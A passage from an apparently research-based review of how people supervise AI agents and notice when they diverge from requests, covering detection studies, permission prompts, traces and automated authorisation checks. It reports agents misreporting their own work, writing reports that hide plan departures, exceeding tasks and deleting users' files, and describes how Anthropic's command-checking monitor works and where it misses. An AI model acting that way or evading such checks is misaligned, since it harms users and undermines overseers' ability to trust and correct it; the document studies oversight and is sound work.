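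Feedback also comes late. The prediction for a reaching movement only has to last until the hand arrives, but the user may not look at her mailbox until the next day. By then, new messages have arrived and she may have forgotten some of the old ones. She can reread her request, but she didn't mention the receipts in it because it never occurred to her that the assistant might touch them.

Some parts of an instruction do lead to a precise prediction. Archived messages stay searchable, so she should be able to find an old newsletter she remembers by searching for it. If it is missing, the mismatch is as obvious as when a person tries to open their hand and it closes. But the brain checks a movement automatically, whereas she would have to think of searching. She also wouldn't learn from finding the newsletter that the receipts were gone.

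## How often users of AI agents notice divergence

In 2026, researchers began planting mistakes in the work of AI agents and counting how many of the mistakes people caught. Most of these experiments use coding agents, which write, change and run software on a person's instructions. Software suits this research because an experimenter can tell for certain whether code is right. Most of the participants could program, so they had a better chance of spotting a mistake than people who delegate tasks they couldn't do themselves.

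### Code that passed its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. For each task, participants read a list of requirements and told the agent to write the code. They could then read or edit the code, run it on their own examples, or ask the agent about it. The code had to pass some automatic tests before they could submit it. The researchers had explained that these tests covered only basic functions, so code could pass them and still be wrong.

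Participants worked in two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with an obvious fault for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. The obvious fault made the tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. The silent defect broke one requirement, but the code still passed the tests. The order varied between participants.

They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the task:

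| Task | Silent defect | People who fixed it | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class timetable | Merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance lists | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Kept the first request listed instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
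| Class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The overall figure of 39% could have been much higher or lower with a different set of defects, so it isn't a general detection rate. The programs were also short enough to read in full, which real software projects rarely are.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second, after the researchers had shown them their first-round results. One participant, who had failed a task they thought had gone well, said, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions." People at work seldom get such prompt feedback on errors they have missed, so the first-round rate may be closer to what an unsuspecting user would achieve, although participants were also still getting used to the set-up.

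### Failing to look, looking in the wrong place and misreading

Dissanayake and colleagues used recordings of each session to work out how far participants got in checking the faulty code.

| Where checking ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
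| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants noticed 32 of the 71 defects (45%) and fixed 28 of them. Of the 43 defects they left unfixed, they failed to look in only six cases, looked at the wrong evidence in 28 (about two-thirds), misread the right evidence in five, and noticed the defect without fixing it in four.

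The billing task shows how easily a participant can choose a sensible test of the requirements that cannot reveal the defect. The program had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The faulty version ignored refunds as if they were cancelled charges. If a participant tests it with a $40 charge and a cancelled $15 charge, it correctly returns $40. If she tests it with a $40 charge and a $40 refund, it still returns $40, when the answer should be zero.

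Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests for them. This can work, but the participant still has to know what the tests cover and leave out. One participant who caught a defect had noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program ignored capital letters, and tested that separately.

The user with the tidied mailbox could go wrong in the same ways. She might read "412 newsletters archived" and close the window without looking at her mailbox. She might look at the wrong evidence by checking that the newsletters have gone from her inbox, which would be true whether the assistant archived or deleted them. Or she might misread the right evidence by searching for a receipt, finding nothing and assuming that the shop never sent one. A reminder to check her mailbox would help only with the first error. This comparison is an inference from programming,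 but the pilots made a similar mistake when they saw their aircraft descending too fast and didn't realise that it was in the wrong mode.

### Confidence is a poor guide

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they left a silent defect unfixed. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). Average confidence on these tasks barely changed when participants saw their results and learned that they had handed over faulty code, going from 4.17 before to 4.09 afterwards.

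*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new interface for reviewing an agent's work raised people's confidence without improving their judgement.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they didn't. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings didn't check more than people who gave themselves low ones, so a rating of 4 means little without that person's usual rating for comparison.

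Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. The longer time includes repairing the defect after finding it, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have led to a fix in the other cases. Time also didn't explain which defects were hard, since people spent longer on the timetable task, where only one person in 12 succeeded, than on the billing task, where nine did.

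Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. If this holds more widely, skill in the task helps more than experience with the tool, and people who use an agent because they lack that skill are less able to fix its mistakes.

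The researchers also recorded participants' eye movements, heart activity and breathing. None of these measures differed reliably between the defects people fixed and those they missed. The experiment gives no sign that people reacted physically to errors they didn't report, which some researchers have suggested happens in choice blindness. But the measurements were averaged over whole tasks, which could have hidden a reaction lasting a second or two.

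### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One remembered an AI system citing an article that didn't exist and said the discovery "snapped me out of it". The researchers used the order of the programming tasks to test how long such an effect lasts.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after the task with the obvious fault. When they did one task with correct code in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. This suggests one task with correct code may be enough to make people less watchful again.

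The numbers are too small to rely on, since only six people contributed the 11 tasks. The 9% figure is also oddly low, because participants fixed about 40% of silent defects when the obvious fault hadn't yet appeared in that round. If an obvious fault makes people more careful for a while, their performance should later fall back to about that level. The low figure is probably partly due to chance, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

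### One dangerous command among many

Coding agents often ask for permission before they act. The user sees a command, such as one to delete a folder, and approves or refuses it. Before the AI company Anthropic replaced this step with an automated check for most users of its coding agent, Claude Code, it tested how well people review these commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test.

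An outside research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of this table follows:

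| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, so the testers caught few dangers that the software missed.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Complacency researchers would expect this decline from their work in aviation, but fatigue could also cause it. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

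Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain a change it had already decided to make. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than people protecting their own work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which gave them a reason to be more careful, and nobody knows which influence was stronger.

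The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for this test. As with automatic undo, even a low rate could mean most blocks are mistaken if real dangers are rare.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found much better detection under different conditions. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the 18 went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. A third relied on an automated reviewer.

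The people who set rules let through 148 of the 245 excessive actions they faced. They had mostly chosen "ask", so the agent still asked them to decide, and they approved 133 of the 148 themselves. The group that decided on every action blocked roughly 60% of excessive actions, about 20 percentage points more than the people who set rules.

That is more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were excessive, so people had frequent reminders to be careful. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among dozens of harmless ones, which is probably closer to ordinary use. The tasks in Yan's experiment were also more familiar. Most people can judge whether an agent should send an email, but they may understand very little from a line of code. The two experiments also counted different things, since a person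 who approves an extra action may have noticed it and welcomed it.

### Approving commands but rejecting plans

Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. This doesn't show that they approve carelessly, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one prompt in 100 deserved a refusal. Users are much more likely to reject Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, turning down 39% of them.

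The difference may come from what people can see. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while a plan gives the user much more information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a file called "setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

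A plan is also closer to what the user had in mind than individual commands are. In Pacherie's terms, the user formed the distal intention, so she can compare the agent's plan with it, but she had no intention about each command to compare that command with. This explanation is an inference. Rejecting a plan also doesn't always mean the user found a mistake in it, since seeing a good plan can make people think of something better.

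Many users stop looking at permission prompts. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. The file study found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of those reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the prompt was uninformative, and some involved both.

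Users may keep approving an agent's actions more for convenience than out of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that they may do so from habit, from fatigue or because they need to get on with their work. A product that treats each approval as proof of what the user wants could therefore start asking her less often because of approvals she gave when she was tired.

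### Approval over months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines how people's reviews change as they get used to AI agents. It follows 400 people who reviewed pull requests written by agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. The researchers divided each person's reviews, in chronological order, into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. Over the same span, the average number of comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

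Between January and June 2025, approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, so growing leniency alone doesn't explain the rise in approval of AI-written changes. Yu and colleagues think habit is the best explanation, because reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less.

Reviewers could also have commented less because the code improved. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. However, a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, whereas improvements in the agents should depend on the date. This is evidence against the better-code explanation but doesn't rule it out, because each reviewer's experience also grew over time. Even at the end of the study, reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes.

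People who use an agent directly seem to change how they supervise it as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

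Anthropic infers that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble, which would be a sensible way to divide their attention. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The product also asked for approval by default, so some newcomers may not have found the setting to turn this off yet.

An interruption does not mean that the user has caught a hidden mistake. In 32% of cases, people interrupted to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked, and in 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 5%, they had changed their minds about what they wanted, a kind of divergence that only the user can detect. Most of these reasons depend on something the user can see or already knows. When a divergence is silent, she has no reason to stop the agent, however closely she is watching.

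### What users notice in everyday work

Records of ordinary use can show which divergences people notice, but not how many they miss. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions of developers working with coding agents and used an AI model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done.

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Microsoft researchers and their collaborators (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities. They identified 6,623 accounts of an agent carrying out a task in a way its user hadn't expected, and sorted them into 23 categories. The table compares the six most common complaints in each study. The two studies' definitions are similar but not identical, and an episode in the coding sessions could count in more than one category.

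| What the agent did | Share of episodes in coding sessions | Share of accounts on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 13.0% |
| Misread what the user wanted | 27.0% | – |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 10.3% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | – |
| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 11.6% | – |
| Went beyond the task | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Kept running without making progress | – | 15.4% |
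| Departed from the expected course or plan | – | 11.5% |
| Used more resources than the task warranted | – | 9.1% |

Three of the four kinds of divergence in the mailbox example appear here: misreading the request, departing from the plan and giving a false report. In a typical false report, the agent said something worked and the developer immediately found that it didn't. According to Tang and colleagues, developers objected less often per message over time, but false reports made up a growing share of their objections.

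In the few episodes with a visible ending, the agent corrected itself without prompting only 3% of the time, and the developer had to object first 91% of the time. These figures make agents look worse at correcting themselves than they are, because the researchers counted an episode only if the developer objected. The data therefore leave out mistakes that agents fixed without drawing an objection, as well as mistakes that nobody found.

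### The most serious failures seem hardest to notice

Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users about the 23 categories of failure. Each participant read short scenarios for five categories, said whether they had experienced each kind of failure, and rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. The failures participants considered most serious were generally those they thought hardest to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61).

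Participants rated bypassing a security control (4.24) and exposing private information (4.14) as the most serious failures. Failures they considered both serious and hard to spot included acting without permission on something important and reporting work that the agent hadn't done. They were much less worried about an agent asking for permission too often (1.93), which is easy to notice.

The ratings are opinions about written scenarios and don't measure whether people notice failures when they happen. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category. Raters may also have judged a failure serious because they thought they wouldn't notice it, so the correlation may partly reflect how people think about risk.

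People asked what has gone wrong for them can report only what they noticed and still remember. At the start of the study, participants described a time when an agent had let them down, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. After they read the scenarios, every category was familiar to at least one of them from experience. Excessive flattery or apology, for instance, was familiar to 13 of the 16 people who rated it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Only one person in 14 reported that an agent had exposed private information. This may be rare, or people may seldom find out when it happens.

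### When people discovered the damage

Public fault reports give more detail about how users discover serious failures. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 incidents from such reports about the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

| When the user noticed | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Before the action began | 0 |
| During the action | 9 |
| After the action, but before further effects | 5 |
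| Only after damage had occurred | 16 |

The zero is less striking given how Yan selected incidents. Yan included only those in which the agent's action, or a change in its controls, had real consequences, so a user who spotted a bad command and refused it would have had nothing to report. Yan also chose well-documented cases and was the only person to classify them, so the table shows how discovery can happen but not how often.

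In 17 of the incidents, the user relied on a control that worked but didn't cover what they thought it did. One Claude Code user had put safety rules in a project folder and expected the agent to follow them whenever it worked there. The software loaded the rules only if the agent opened a file with one specific tool. The agent used a different method and corrupted a file. The user had no visible reason to doubt the safety rules and discovered the damage days later, after the corrupted version had spread to the backups.

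In an incident much like the mailbox example, a user reported that an agent tried to move some folders and failed because the destination wasn't empty. The agent then deleted the originals, and the user lost five project folders with no backup.

Noticing in time doesn't always prevent harm. One user typed "STOP" when an agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then tried to undo its changes with a command that can destroy unsaved work. Across the 30 incidents, users' attempts to intervene contained the problem completely in six cases and partly in eight.

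### Regret after a successful result

People can also object to an agent's actions even when they have no complaint about the result. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, send messages and run commands. After each task, the students rated several aspects of it from 1 to 5.

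One task was to write and send an email to a professor. OpenClaw sent it without showing it to the student first. The students rated the task fairly successful (3.70), but rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting much higher (4.65). All 20 mentioned the missing preview or confirmation when asked what had been confusing or risky. One admitted telling the agent to send the email, but still thought it should have waited for someone to review the message.

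Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but wishes it hadn't acted without asking. The evidence that students thought the work was competent is weaker than the evidence that they felt regret. The email received the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some students may have been unhappy with its content as well as with the agent sending it without asking.

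A clearer case came from a task in which the agent planned a two-day schedule. Students rated the result highly (4.30), but eight of the 20 were surprised that OpenClaw had also saved a file to their folder without mentioning it. The experiments with brain-computer interfaces suggested that people would rarely object to an extra step that served their goal. These eight students did object, perhaps because they could see the file and knew they hadn't made it. The other 12 didn't bring it up. They may not have minded the file, or may not have seen it.

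## Interfaces that show what was expected beside what happened

In most cases where people handed over faulty code in the programming experiment, they had checked it, but in a way that couldn't reveal the fault. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that users need help to recognise when the evidence in front of them can't support the conclusion they are about to draw. One way to help is to put the right evidence next to what the user expected. The comparator suggests four things an interface would have to supply:

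| Part of the comparison | Reaching for a cup | Delegating a task |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The forward model's prediction | An agreed plan, stated assumptions and limits |
| Feedback | Sight and touch | A live view, a trace or a record of changes |
| Comparison | Automatic subtraction | A checklist, or expected changes beside actual ones |
| Alarm | An error above the threshold | A question, a blocked action or a pause |

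This mapping is a design inference. Someone reviewing an agent's work has to compare what was expected with what happened deliberately, so a display could copy the structure of that comparison and still work badly. The studies below tested particular designs, not the mapping as a whole.

### Agreeing on what should happen

*Magentic-UI* (2025) is a research system whose agent can browse the web, run code and handle files. The agent first proposes a plan as a list of steps, which the user can edit directly or ask to change in a message. Nothing runs until she presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept", so she can see how the agent has interpreted her request while a mistake is still easy to correct. But the list on the screen differs from the agent's internal version of the plan, so the software has to translate her edits. If it translates them incorrectly, the agent will follow a different plan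 from the one she approved.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this kind of involvement in a larger experiment. In a simulated environment, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers studied the effect of involving people at each stage. Involvement helped people repair imperfect plans and fix mistakes in execution, but it didn't make their trust match whether the outcome was right. It also took a lot of mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions, and made the plan worse in some tasks.

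The researchers suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting an agent that was wrong. Such a plan could also hide errors from later checks. Suppose the mailbox assistant proposes to "find old newsletters, clear them from the inbox and report the total", and the user approves, thinking "clear" means "archive". If the assistant then deletes the newsletters and reports that it has cleared them, she will see no mismatch between the result and the plan she approved.

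*Waypoint* (2026) describes an interface meant to make coding agents' plans easier to question. It highlights the decisions in a plan, lists what must be true before the user accepts the work, and lets the user comment on, edit or reject individual parts. Participants found it easier to give feedback on specific parts and felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions. They also said they were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan on its own (an average rating of 3.88, against 3.38 for the comparison), though people could feel just as willing when the plan is bad.

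No plan covers everything, so the agent has to fill gaps. *AgentHabit* (2026) classifies what agents do when they lack information they need. An agent may ask and wait, ask while continuing, continue and flag its assumption, continue without flagging it, or leave out the affected part without explanation. A flagged assumption gives the user something to check. If the agent reports, "I treated every message with an unsubscribe link as a newsletter," she can point out that shops put those links in receipts too. If the agent makes the same assumption silently, she has to work it out from the results.

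*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) proposes also displaying the other routes an agent could validly have taken. The agent finishes the task without interrupting the user, who then reviews the alternatives and narrows them to the ones she would accept. This suits a request for travel options, where she can still choose an alternative, but it would help less with a deletion she can't reverse.

Limits can be more useful than a plan because they give a precise expectation even when the request is vague. A user who would accept anywhere from 390 to 420 archived newsletters can still expect zero deletions, so a single deletion is a clear mismatch. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle incomplete instructions, unclear limits made agents less likely to comply, and agents seldom asked about them. The paper advises users to state which information the agent may open, which operations it may perform,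 which changes need approval, and whether they want a diagnosis, a proposed change or a completed change. This advice follows from the results, but the study didn't test whether it works. A written limit also protects the user only if the software enforces it, which didn't happen for the Claude Code user whose safety rules never loaded.

### Announcing the next action

A plan sets the expectation once, at the start, but automation can also renew it before each action. *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which people supervised a simulated aircraft and received messages about what the system was about to do next. The messages made people more willing to accept the system and improved their performance. According to Pagliari and colleagues, the messages also strengthened people's sense of control. This fits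 the helping hands study, in which people felt more agency over movements when they had heard the matching instruction beforehand.

An announcement describes what the machine will do, which may differ from what it should do. A supervisor who knows the right manoeuvre can compare the two, but one who doesn't may take the announcement as her expectation. A wrong action will then look right to her because it happens as announced. If an AI agent takes hundreds of steps, she would also have hundreds of announcements to read, so a designer would probably have to reserve announcements for steps with lasting effects.

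The machine can also show how sure it is. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, analysed data from 34 people who went left or right to avoid a cloud of moving dots. On some trials the system made the choice. It displayed its confidence, from 1 to 100, on half of all trials.

People showed stronger binding when they saw the confidence figures. Binding also varied with the system's reliability, but only when the figures were shown. In the comparator's terms, a user could use a confidence figure to predict how large an error to expect, and check doubtful steps more closely. This works only if the figures are accurate, as the researchers made sure they were. The researchers measured agency only by binding, partly to avoid the biases of ratings, so the doubts about binding also apply to their conclusion.

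### Watching the agent work

Many agents that operate websites offer a live view, in which the user can see each click and take over. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people supervise an agent through such a view. The researchers built web pages containing 16 kinds of dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a consent box already ticked or a fee that appears late. Participants either used the pages themselves or supervised an agent on a split screen, with the agent's plan as text on one side and its actions on the other.

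In 14 of the 16 tasks, people supervising the agent were less likely to fall for the manipulation than people working alone. But supervisors more often said they hadn't noticed the manipulative elements (66% of the time, compared with 59%). This gap is small and based on self-reports, but participants' comments help explain it.

Supervisors often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping protected them even when they hadn't identified the trick. Otherwise, they tended to look only at what the agent had selected. "I did not even see other ones," one participant said of the products the agent passed over. Eight people described switching between the two panels and often missing actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention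 for the page.

A live view therefore provides plenty of feedback, but mostly about the path the agent took. In the mailbox example, a user who was watching might see the receipts go, but she would be less likely to see the newsletters the assistant had overlooked. The researchers suggest showing which sections the agent inspected and putting highlights and reasons directly on the web page, so that users needn't look back and forth, but they didn't test these changes.

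### Traces and records of what changed

People delegate tasks partly so that they don't have to watch the work. When they come back, they usually rely on a trace, which is the record of steps, reasons and screenshots that the agent shows them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, published by Microsoft researchers in February 2026, reports three studies of traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

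In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once in Magentic-UI. They found the traces long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, the participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart held only two.

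A trace can therefore be wrong about the very thing the user needs it to show, and the agent's final report may be a worse guide. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared what agents wrote before and after a task with a separate record of their actions. The final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. When an agent had departed from its plan, its report tended to describe something closer to the plan than what it had done, and this gap was larger when the departure was larger. A user who compares the plan with the report may find that they agree because the agent, which wrote both, left the departure out of the report.

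A similar problem arose in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, when a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel indicated that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had ordered the valve to close. Operators took hours to diagnose the fault. A message such as "412 newsletters archived" has the same weakness if the software prints it because the assistant issued a command, without checking where the newsletters went.

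An interface can instead show the result in the place where the work happened. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, built a simple version of this into a web application for managing posts and user accounts. When the assistant changed something, such as the user's profile, the application opened the relevant page so that the user could see the new state as well as read the assistant's reply.

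Seventy-three students took part in the experiment. Both groups with access to the assistant had this feature, so the results can't show whether it helped anyone catch a mistake. The feature would also work better for some mistakes than for others. A user who opened the updated profile would see a misspelt name there, but not an unwanted change to somebody else's account. To find that, they would need a list of everything that changed.

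Even a record from the environment can mislead. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate software, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that information about a system may be hidden, delayed or out of date when an agent reads it. They also note that one high-level command can bundle many small steps, which often makes the work easier to log but each mistake more serious. For example, a single command could empty a folder, and its one-line log entry would give little idea of how much was deleted.

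### Checking each requirement

The second Microsoft study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants saw an agent's answer to a question and judged whether it was correct. A flowchart showed the sequence of steps. A cited summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked which ones the agent had met, and set out its assumptions.

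| Design | Wrong answers people caught | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 542 seconds |

People did best with the specification but also took longest. Each design came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A sensible sequence can still include a step that went wrong, and a flowchart makes the sequence easier to see than the details of each step.

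For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with an ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

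The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a gap between two averages in standard deviations:

g ≈ (average with the new design − average with the old design) ÷ standard deviation

They also made a slight correction for the small sample. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | g (95% interval) |
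|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Accuracy over all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People found errors faster with the new interface, but their accuracy barely improved, and they felt more confident when they missed an error. None of these effects is certain, because the intervals are wide and the one for time includes zero.

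The new interface saved time and improved accuracy, but it didn't help people catch more wrong answers, which is the relevant measure for someone worried about silent divergence. Judging by the averages reported for each type of answer, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new interface. Accuracy improved only because people wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

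One likely reason is that the researchers prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement wrongly described there as complete still got a green tick. They suggest that the visible ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence. One participant complained that the system seemed "100% confident" in them. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Because they could use a web browser, many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces.

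A better checklist would base each tick on a record the agent didn't write, and use a different mark where the only evidence is the agent's own report. The Microsoft results make this a reasonable next step, but they don't show that it would help people catch more errors.

Users must also be able to judge what the checklist shows them. *MUSE* (2026) tested an interface that warns people about an agent's possible mistakes in data analysis and lets them fix them immediately. Unverified assumptions about how the data was organised made up 56% of the recurring mistakes. An agent might assume that a column headed "amount" was in dollars when it was in cents. Yet participants gave little attention to warnings about the meaning and structure of the data, revising the work in response to two of them and asking about one. They may have lacked the background knowledge to tell whether those warnings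 mattered.

### Questions and automated checks

A display of differences is useless if nobody opens it, so an interface also needs to get the user's attention in time to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of ways people and agents fail to work together, warns that users may regain control only after an agent has begun or finished an action with serious consequences.

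An agent can ask a question when its instructions don't settle a choice. Participants in the first Microsoft study liked such questions and wanted more of them, preferably grouped into one interruption. But *Agentic Path Maps* notes that asking about every assumption in a complex task has drawbacks. It seems sensible to ask when the possible answers lead to very different results and a wrong choice would be hard for the user to reverse. For example, the agent could list its assumption about whether an old product update counts as a newsletter, but it should ask whether to delete it.

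Software can also compare each action with the request and flag mismatches itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check in its coding agent, in which a separate AI model reads the user's messages and the command the agent is about to run, then judges whether the user authorised that command. This is a stricter test than whether the command would help with the user's goal. In one past incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a software project. The agent issued a command that deleted branches from the shared server, although the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer. The check is designed to block such a command.

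The checking model doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed them partly so that the agent couldn't persuade the checker to approve a bad command, and found that including them made the checker worse at catching bad commands. When the checker received the commands without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because it couldn't compare the actions with the requests.

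The check first uses a quick filter to flag possible problems, and a slower stage then reconsiders them.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The figures for harmless actions come from 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. The figures for overstepping come from only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it treated a request to tidy a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

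### Wishes nobody stated

Such a check compares an action with what the user has written, which may not include everything she cares about. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) examined when people step in while an agent uses the web, and found that they often didn't mention preferences, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent going against them. Until then, the agent's choice was consistent with all its instructions.

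A check that blocks everything the user hasn't authorised can still protect some of her unstated wishes. If she asks an assistant to archive her newsletters, the check will stop it from unsubscribing her from them, even if she never thought to forbid that. But it can't protect the newsletter that contains her membership records, because her request authorises archiving it. The interface can only help by listing the newsletters early enough for her to recognise that one and change her mind.

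### What false alarms cost

A stricter check also interrupts more often. On a task with 200 harmless actions, Anthropic's quick filter alone would raise about 17 false alarms, while both stages together would raise fewer than one on average. Even so, if only one action in 1,000 overstepped the request, about one in six alarms from the two-stage check would be real, by the formula from the automatic undo system.

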